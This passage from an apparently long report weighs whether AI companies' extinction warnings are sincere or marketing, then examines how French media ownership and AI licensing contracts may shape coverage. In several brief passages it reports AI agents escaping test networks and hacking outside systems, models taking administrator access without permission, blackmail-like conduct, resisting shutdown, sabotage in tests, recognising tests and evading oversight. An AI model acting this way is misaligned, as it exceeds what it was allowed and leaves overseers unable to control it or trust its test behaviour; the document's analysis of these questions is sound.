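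The companies had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

The timing of the warnings also raised suspicion. Within the same two weeks in June, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In September, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).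 The article adds that safety work received only about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July.

*Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports Anthropic's answer about the new model. The company said it wanted to slow down future models that could fully automate AI research, not the current ones. This is consistent, but it postponed the sacrifice while the company kept selling new models.

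None of this shows that fear attracts money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both encouraged investors and alarmed researchers. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so he has an interest in the debate too.

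AI shares fell sharply when Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed slower development in September 2026, according to Dagens PS. Altman also ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year, calling it "ill-advised" amid concerns about safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking private investment, though, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

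Critics disagree about what the companies are trying to sell. Blast argued that danger impresses investors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued nearly the opposite in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, so it is "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to future shareholders, supports his view by saying that the market will reward safe AI.

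A company that wanted to sell safety would normally present its own products as safe. Anthropic, however, told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

The prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, however. Companies going public routinely list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, partly because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to sue. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had included a parody prospectus that gave no guarantee that the company's products would not cause civilisation to collapse. Six weeks later, Anthropic's actual prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".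 Lawyers would have had reason to include those words even if no executive believed them, but the risk list is also an odd place to advertise because it gives investors reasons not to buy the shares.

### Regulatory capture

The second premise, that the companies gain from rules that burden rivals, is easier to defend. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over its regulators. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative American site, points out that the outside audits Amodei wants are a fixed cost. If an audit cost $10 million, it would take about 0.06 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that KJZZ reports for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but it could bankrupt a start-up.

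Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. The Townhall columnist finds it telling that Amodei's essay called for audits but did not mention product liability.

How much a law would help the largest companies depends on its wording. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as the pause letter in effect did by limiting its proposed halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The main losers might then be other large companies. The columnist thinks Meta would be the most exposed, because it offers open models that anyone can download.

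Sacks also asked why Amodei and Altman needed the government at all. He wrote that they led the field and could slow down whenever they liked, and that if they did not, people would know their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a reasonable test of sincerity, and OpenAI partly passed it that month by halting the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. But a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and Sacks himself thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

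Sacks accused the companies of self-interest but did not rule out that the danger was real. In the same post, he admitted he could not see what they saw in their laboratories, and said he would support a slowdown if the unreleased models were frightening enough.

### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

French writers who call the warnings marketing often don't make this distinction. If executives would give the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, hearing it is no reason to raise or lower one's estimate of the danger.

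Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and that executives would be 90 percent likely to warn of the danger if it were real and 60 percent likely to invent it if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 14 percent. If executives were equally likely to warn in both cases, the estimate would stay at 10 percent, and the reader would have to look elsewhere for evidence but could not conclude that the danger is imaginary.

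Reassurances deserve the same caution. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically minimised the risks of their products. Yann LeCun and Mensch also run AI companies, so a journalist who discounts Amodei's fears because of his shares should discount their confidence too.

The marketing argument is weakest when the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society organisations signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before any of his shares vested. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said she was shocked by the posts from Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger, but told the BBC that some of the alarm might be "PR and marketing", according to Dagens PS.

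*Against AI Regulatory Capture* offers a reason to doubt Coxon's independence. The first three accounts to promote his post reportedly belonged to people who run groups financed through a fund that directs Jaan Tallinn's donations. Tallinn is an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another investor. Journalists should report such ties. But a rich person who feared AI might well pay for safety research and also invest in the company that seemed most careful, so the donations don't show that anyone was trying to raise the share price. They also can't account for all the academics who signed the extinction statement.

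Warnings can also harm the company that makes them. Anthropic told investors that its position on safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). It is therefore an example of harm from the company's safety policies rather than from warning about extinction.

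Public warnings could also help people who sue an AI company after an accident, because its lawyers could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the danger. A company might still accept these drawbacks if it expected to gain more from investors or favourable rules. Marketing could therefore explain some executives' warnings, but showing this would require evidence about each executive.

### What does a resemblance to films prove?

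People who call the warnings science fiction usually do so because the warnings resemble familiar stories. Gaspard Koenig called the fear of a machine that escapes its makers an old fantasy, and AFP said in a French explainer in June 2023 that films had inspired it. But resembling a film doesn't make something impossible. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, and he described a time machine in another novel. Readers could not have told from the novels alone which invention was possible.

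Comparisons with religion, such as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's, have the same weakness. The Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public.

A more reasonable version of the worry is that people may find a scenario too convincing because they can picture it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative minds seem vivid, but says researchers still need to test how much this matters.

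### A chain of uncertain steps

The best sceptical argument is that extinction would require several things to go wrong in succession, and each is uncertain. Swoboda and colleagues describe five steps in the usual scenario: an AI has badly specified goals, pursues survival and resources, improves itself, resists correction and finally defeats humanity.

If each of these five steps had a 50 percent chance of happening once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. Small disagreements about each step produce very different totals, which helps explain why informed people disagree so much. The multiplication can also mislead, because a sceptic can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting one step into three, and because there may be other routes to the same disaster, such as an engineered virus.

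Some sceptics add that people would have several chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a dangerous machine in the first place. Other critics argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, at least until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and switch the computers off. He later came to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

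Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources by trading shares or deceiving people, so the best opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds one. They regard the pause letter as an attempt to take one of these opportunities. On this view, the sceptics' argument is a reason to take warnings seriously while there is time to act on them.

The events of 2026 support the first step, that developers can fail to specify what they want, more clearly than the others. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exploited unknown software flaws to escape their networks and hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Whoever set the test presumably wanted the agents to solve it themselves.

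Four of Anthropic's models also entered outside computer systems without permission during security tests. Mills reports that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. People who warn of extinction expect an AI to seek resources such as access to more systems. But Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents support the argument about badly chosen aims and methods, but offer little support for the film scenario in which a machine turns against its makers.

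The evidence that models resist correction is more ambiguous. Anthropic has reported sabotage and manipulation in controlled tests, but researchers design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the models may have been responding to an artificial situation. The company also admits that models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse elsewhere.

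According to the prospectus Nolan quotes, the company's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including research on safety. This makes it more plausible that AI could speed up its own development, but it does not establish that the people in charge would lose control of it.

Schmidt asked whether anyone would notice, and the evidence is now mixed. People discovered the incidents of 2026, so at least some checks worked. But Anthropic warned investors that its agents might soon act faster than human reviewers could follow, and that its models were getting better at getting around oversight.

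Nobody has observed an AI do anything close to the last step, which is defeating every government that tries to stop an attack. Breaking into a company's servers is very different, and a French journalist could fairly call that last step speculative. Calling the whole scenario science fiction was easier to defend in 2023, before agents had broken out of test environments.

Some critics accept that extinction is possible but want more attention paid to more likely disasters. The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* describes a US Navy system that wrongly reported a Chinese ship was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear programme. Helicopters took off to board the ship before someone checked the information. The columnist is probably right that such a mistake is far more likely than extinction, but that does not make extinction unlikely enough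 to ignore. In reply to such critics, *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely disregard it.

### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

The distraction argument is about the effects of the warnings, whether or not they are true. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction encourages hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and disinformation.

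Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The third experiment covered all three questions.

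The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points, but this effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer statistically significant.

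In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, even though one of them is the end of humanity.

One result in the second experiment gives some support to the distraction argument. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. But the two experiments differed in that participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

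The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, though the experiments count against a large and reliable distraction effect. Hoes doesn't seem to have hoped to vindicate the warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reports that she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings.

The experiments included no French participants, and reading five headlines in one sitting is different from following the news for years. More importantly, the experiments did not test how editors and legislators divide their attention. A reader can worry about extinction and disinformation at the same time, but a front page has room for only one lead story, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point about funding and regulation, and cites other researchers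 who argue that influential policy agendas can make existing harms less visible.

The evidence about legislators is mostly anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues note that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. In Britain, the House of Lords said that fears for human survival were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These politicians evidently heard the warnings without neglecting everything else, but other governments might not.

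The schedule for France Inter's special day in February 2025 gives no sign that warnings of extinction distracted from other concerns about AI. A researcher could test the argument properly by counting French articles about biased algorithms, surveillance and working conditions in the weeks before and after each major warning. If their number fell while coverage of extinction rose, and no other news explained the fall, the critics would have much better evidence than they do now.

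### What could a reporter fairly write?

A reporter can mention a company's interests without using them to decide whether its warning is true. The reporter first needs to find out who owns shares, who pays for the research and who would benefit from a proposed law. The reporter then needs to ask people without those interests about the danger, and to check any incident the company cites. Sceptics' interests and claims need the same checks.

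A short report on Amodei's position in December 2026 might read:

Dario Amodei, who holds a large stake in Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down. Critics say the rules he supports would burden his competitors. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't sell chatbots, also fear that people could lose control of AI. Yann LeCun, whose company is developing a different kind of AI, thinks that fear is unfounded. This summer, AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. None of these incidents threatened humanity's survival, and researchers disagree about whether a more capable system could.

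## Do newsroom habits, owners and AI contracts explain the coverage?

French journalists who call the warnings marketing may do so because they believe it. But many French journalists worry that AI will take their jobs. Xavier Niel, a businessman who has put money into Le Monde, and Rodolphe Saadé, who has put money into BFMTV, have both invested in the French AI company Mistral. Le Monde and AFP sell their articles to AI companies. Job fears, investments and contracts could each affect how the media cover the warnings, but no known source shows that any of them did, and much of the scepticism is older than the investments and contracts.

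### What journalists said in spring 2023

The best evidence about newsroom habits comes from interviews held around the time the pause letter and the extinction statement were published. In *Ressenti et questionnements des journalistes français face au phénomène de l'intelligence artificielle*, Watine (2024) reports on 30 interviews he conducted between 17 March and 17 June 2023 for a project at Université Laval in Quebec. Fourteen interviewees worked for regional dailies, such as Sud-Ouest and La Voix du Nord, and three for AFP. Others came from Le Parisien, L'Express, the television channels LCI and TV5 Monde, and the news site Actu.fr. The other seven were freelancers or former journalists who had become trainers. None came from Le Monde, Libération, Le Figaro or BFMTV.

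Watine chose people who had written about AI since the launch of ChatGPT, who ran a technology section, or whose colleagues recommended them for their expertise. Some still told him at first that they were not experts. Before ChatGPT, they had often had almost no interest in AI. Colleagues who had to write about the pause letter at short notice probably knew even less than these specialists, and would have had good reason to rely on AFP's text or call an expert they already knew.

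Twenty-one of the 30 respondents had serious concerns about AI in journalism, including unreliable sources and job losses. One said they did not know everything AI could do but could easily imagine a newspaper without journalists very soon. Another expected a newsroom of 200 to need only about 100 people. But 21 also said that AI was not yet a priority for their employers, who were more worried about falling sales, social networks and disinformation. One respondent described an "almost existential" anxiety among all journalists about whether their companies would survive.

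Worries like these could lead reporters to cover AI's present harms more than the risks of a superintelligence, and may have done so during the Paris counter-summit. But Watine's interviews can't show that this happened. Most of his twelve questions were about journalism, including one on job cuts at the German publisher Axel Springer. None was about extinction, so respondents who never mentioned it may still have had views on it.

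Watine asked respondents about the pause letter, though the first interviews took place before it became public. More than half were sceptical about a pause. One called the people who wanted it *pompiers-pyromanes* (firefighters who start fires), an image Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had used years before. The respondent said these people had spent millions developing something and then announced that it must not go too far. Watine encourages this reading by attributing the calls for a pause to the main promoters of AI, although the heads of the leading companies had refused one.

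The respondents' other remarks suggest that fear for their jobs does not explain this suspicion. The one who spoke of firefighters was enthusiastic about AI, compared ChatGPT with the arrival of the smartphone and wanted journalism students to throw themselves into learning about it. Another thought pauses were useless and the real question was who profited from AI. This respondent expected AI to bring journalism nothing and to speed up its decline. The two distrusted the pause for much the same reason, though they disagreed about AI. A third dismissed moratoriums but wanted bans and constraints, so doubting the letter did not necessarily mean opposing regulation.

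An experiment could test the explanation directly. Researchers would first ask journalists how much they feared for their jobs, then give them two press releases, one about a warning of extinction and one about biased recruitment software, and ask which they would cover. If the most fearful journalists chose the recruitment software much more often than their colleagues, the explanation would be more credible. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested readers rather than journalists.

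### Xavier Niel and Le Monde

Some of Watine's respondents suspected that press owners would use AI to save on staff. Niel and Saadé, two of the best-known investors in French media, also hope to profit from AI directly. *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* (Berthelot and Patel, 2023) reported that both were early investors in Mistral. Niel's telecoms group Iliad and Saadé's shipping group CMA CGM had each promised €100 million to Kyutai, a new nonprofit laboratory in Paris that publishes its research openly.

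An investor in Mistral could gain from newspapers that play down the risk of extinction, since strict rules on advanced models might hurt the company. But Niel and Saadé founded Kyutai with Eric Schmidt, who came to regard AI as an existential risk. So we can't infer from their investments what they think of the warnings, let alone what they would want a newspaper to print.

Mistral raised its first money in June 2023, two months after Le Monde published Yann LeCun's attack on a slowdown, so Niel cannot have been protecting a stake in Mistral then. He did still hold shares in Le Monde's parent company. In September 2023 his holding company, NJJ Presse, bought another investor's stake in Le Monde and promised to transfer all its shares to a fund that defends press freedom, according to Reuters' *Xavier Niel buys Czech investor Kretinsky's stake in Le Monde* (2023). The Fund for Press Independence,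 a nonprofit Niel had started, later took over 99.9 percent of NJJ Presse, according to TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund*.

The fund is only partly independent, because Niel appoints four of its six directors. The chairman of a parliamentary inquiry nevertheless described it as independent when Niel appeared there in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 60* (2026). The fund's statutes do forbid it to sell its shares in Le Monde's parent company. The journalists can also veto the choice of an editor and, since 2023, an editor's dismissal before the end of a term. An owner would therefore find it hard to get more favourable articles about Mistral by replacing the editor. These rules do less to prevent reporters from being cautious, on their own initiative, about a powerful investor.

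Le Monde's interview with Arthur Mensch in February 2026 is the article most likely to arouse suspicion, because Niel had invested in Mensch's company and the headline carried Mensch's dismissal of the American warnings. But Mensch ran the best-known AI company in France and was attending an AI summit, which is reason enough to interview him. The publicly owned France Inter also conducted the interview jointly with the newspaper. Libération, which neither Niel nor Saadé owns, had published a similar accusation from Antonio Casilli in June 2023.

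### Rodolphe Saadé and BFMTV

CMA CGM completed its €1.55 billion purchase of BFMTV's parent company in July 2024, according to The Local (2024), so Saadé did not yet own the channel when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. By the Paris summit, he owned both the channel and a stake in Mistral.

The connection became closer in April 2025, when CMA CGM (2025) announced a five-year, €100 million partnership with Mistral. It included an "AI Media Lab" in Marseille, where Mistral's specialists and the group's journalists would develop tools. Reuters' *Shipping giant CMA CGM and French AI startup target customer service* (2025) reported that one was a fact-checking system for the group's media, including BFMTV. A year later, Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) still listed fact-checking among the group's uses of AI. A BFMTV reporter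 who covers Mensch's views on extinction may therefore be reporting on a company that the channel's owner has invested in and that supplies the newsroom.

The broadcasting regulator, Arcom (2024), approved the takeover after CMA CGM made commitments on honest reporting, pluralism and the newsrooms' independence. Saadé had already told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that it was not his role to intervene in editorial lines, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2024). At his newspapers, journalists get a consultative vote on a new editor's plans, which is weaker than the veto at Le Monde. He did not object to a similar vote at BFMTV but left the decision to the channel's managers.

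Laurent Guimier, who oversaw news for Saadé's media division, told the same inquiry that the group's newspapers name their owner whenever they mention CMA CGM. As he described it, the rule does not cover companies in which CMA CGM has merely invested, such as Mistral.

The hearing took place a few days after a dispute at La Provence, Saadé's Marseille daily. Managers had suspended its editor, Aurélien Viers, over a front page they thought could make readers believe the paper had given drug dealers a platform. They reinstated him after a weekend. Jean-Christophe Tortora, head of the media division, said the decision was his own and that he had only informed Saadé. Saadé said he had asked Tortora to take whatever measures were necessary.

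The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that the group's managers were willing to discipline an editor over a front page. It also shows that open interference is hard to keep quiet, since members of parliament were asking about it within a week. A similar dispute over an article about Mistral or the extinction warnings would be good evidence of an owner's influence, but none seems to have come to light.

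Detecting subtler influence by an owner would require comparing BFMTV, which changed owners in July 2024, with franceinfo, which did not. A researcher could use transcripts from before and after that date to measure the share of each channel's guests who dismissed the warnings. If the share rose only at BFMTV, the researcher would still need to rule out other causes, such as a new presenter or competition with CNews.

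### The contracts

In March 2024 Le Monde became the first French news organisation to sign an agreement with OpenAI. It later signed with the search company Perplexity and with Meta, according to *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026). AFP signed with Mistral in January 2025, according to an AFP dispatch published by the International Business Times.

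| Seller and buyer | Date | What the buyer may use | May it train models on the articles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Monde, OpenAI | March 2024 | articles, for answers in ChatGPT | yes |
| AFP, Mistral | January 2025 | text dispatches in six languages and the archive since 1983 | no |
| Le Monde, Perplexity | May 2025 | articles, for answers | no |
| Le Monde, Meta | December 2025 | articles, for answers by its assistant | not stated |

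The OpenAI and Mistral contracts run for several years, but the parties have not published the exact lengths or prices. Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI excludes photographs and text from news agencies, so the newspaper is not reselling AFP's dispatches. Mensch said AFP's articles would form a module that Mistral could disconnect when the contract expired.

Le Monde told readers that its agreement with OpenAI would "in no way hinder" its journalists' freedom to investigate the company, and that the paper would expand its reporting on AI. AFP said in its press release that it was compromising neither its ethics nor its editorial rigour. Both organisations had just agreed to a sale when they made these statements, but anyone with access to Le Monde's archive could check its promise by counting its investigations of OpenAI before and after March 2024.

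Brooker reports that Le Monde also shares 25 percent of its revenue from the AI contracts with its staff journalists, as a yearly bonus. Louis Dreyfus, the newspaper's chief executive, told her he had seen no drawbacks so far.

It is hard to say how much this money matters without knowing the sums. Le Monde's parent group had revenues of €309.5 million in 2024 and a pre-tax profit of €10.6 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. If the contracts brought in €10 million a year, they would provide about 3 percent of the group's revenue, but it would have trouble staying profitable without them. A quarter of that €10 million, divided among a newsroom of 570, would give each person about €4,400. The real figures could be much lower or higher.

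AFP made a profit of only €1.1 million in 2023, so even a modest contract could make a difference to it. But it received €113.3 million from the French state that year for its public-interest mission, more than a third of its revenue. If funding influences AFP's coverage, the government's enthusiasm for AI investment probably matters more than Mistral's.

### Interests that point in different directions

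The AI contracts came too late to explain the scepticism of 2023. AFP began talking to Mistral in early 2024, more than six months after publishing its explainer that linked the fear of extinction to science-fiction films. Gaspard Koenig, Daniel Innerarity and Casilli had all made their criticisms before Le Monde signed with OpenAI. The dates don't rule out the influence of other commercial ties, however, since Facebook and Google were already paying Le Monde to use its articles.

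It is also unclear what coverage the buyers would want. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement, while no leader from Meta did, and LeCun ridiculed the danger when he worked there. Le Monde could not please both companies by taking one side. It also printed Mensch's accusation against the American executives, which was an attack on one of its own customers.

Money alone doesn't easily explain AFP's coverage either. In September 2026, about twenty months after signing its contract with Mistral, AFP reported Jacob Coxon's resignation at length and quoted no sceptics, although Mistral's chief executive had called such risks science fiction that February.

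An AI company might care more about coverage of other subjects, such as copyright lawsuits, security failures or the treatment of its staff, than about coverage of extinction warnings. If a contract made editors more cautious, they might decide not to commission an investigation, and a study of articles about extinction would miss that. Former journalists might be able to describe such cases, especially if they had kept emails or notes.

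For articles that did appear, a researcher could compare a newspaper that signed an AI contract with one that did not. Suppose the share of Le Monde's articles about the warnings that used the marketing frame fell from 40 percent in the year before its March 2024 contract to 25 percent in the year after, while the share at a newspaper without a contract fell from 40 to 30 percent. The contract could then account for only 5 points of Le Monde's 15-point drop, assuming that the two newspapers would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption is doubtful if one of them hired a new technology editor that spring.
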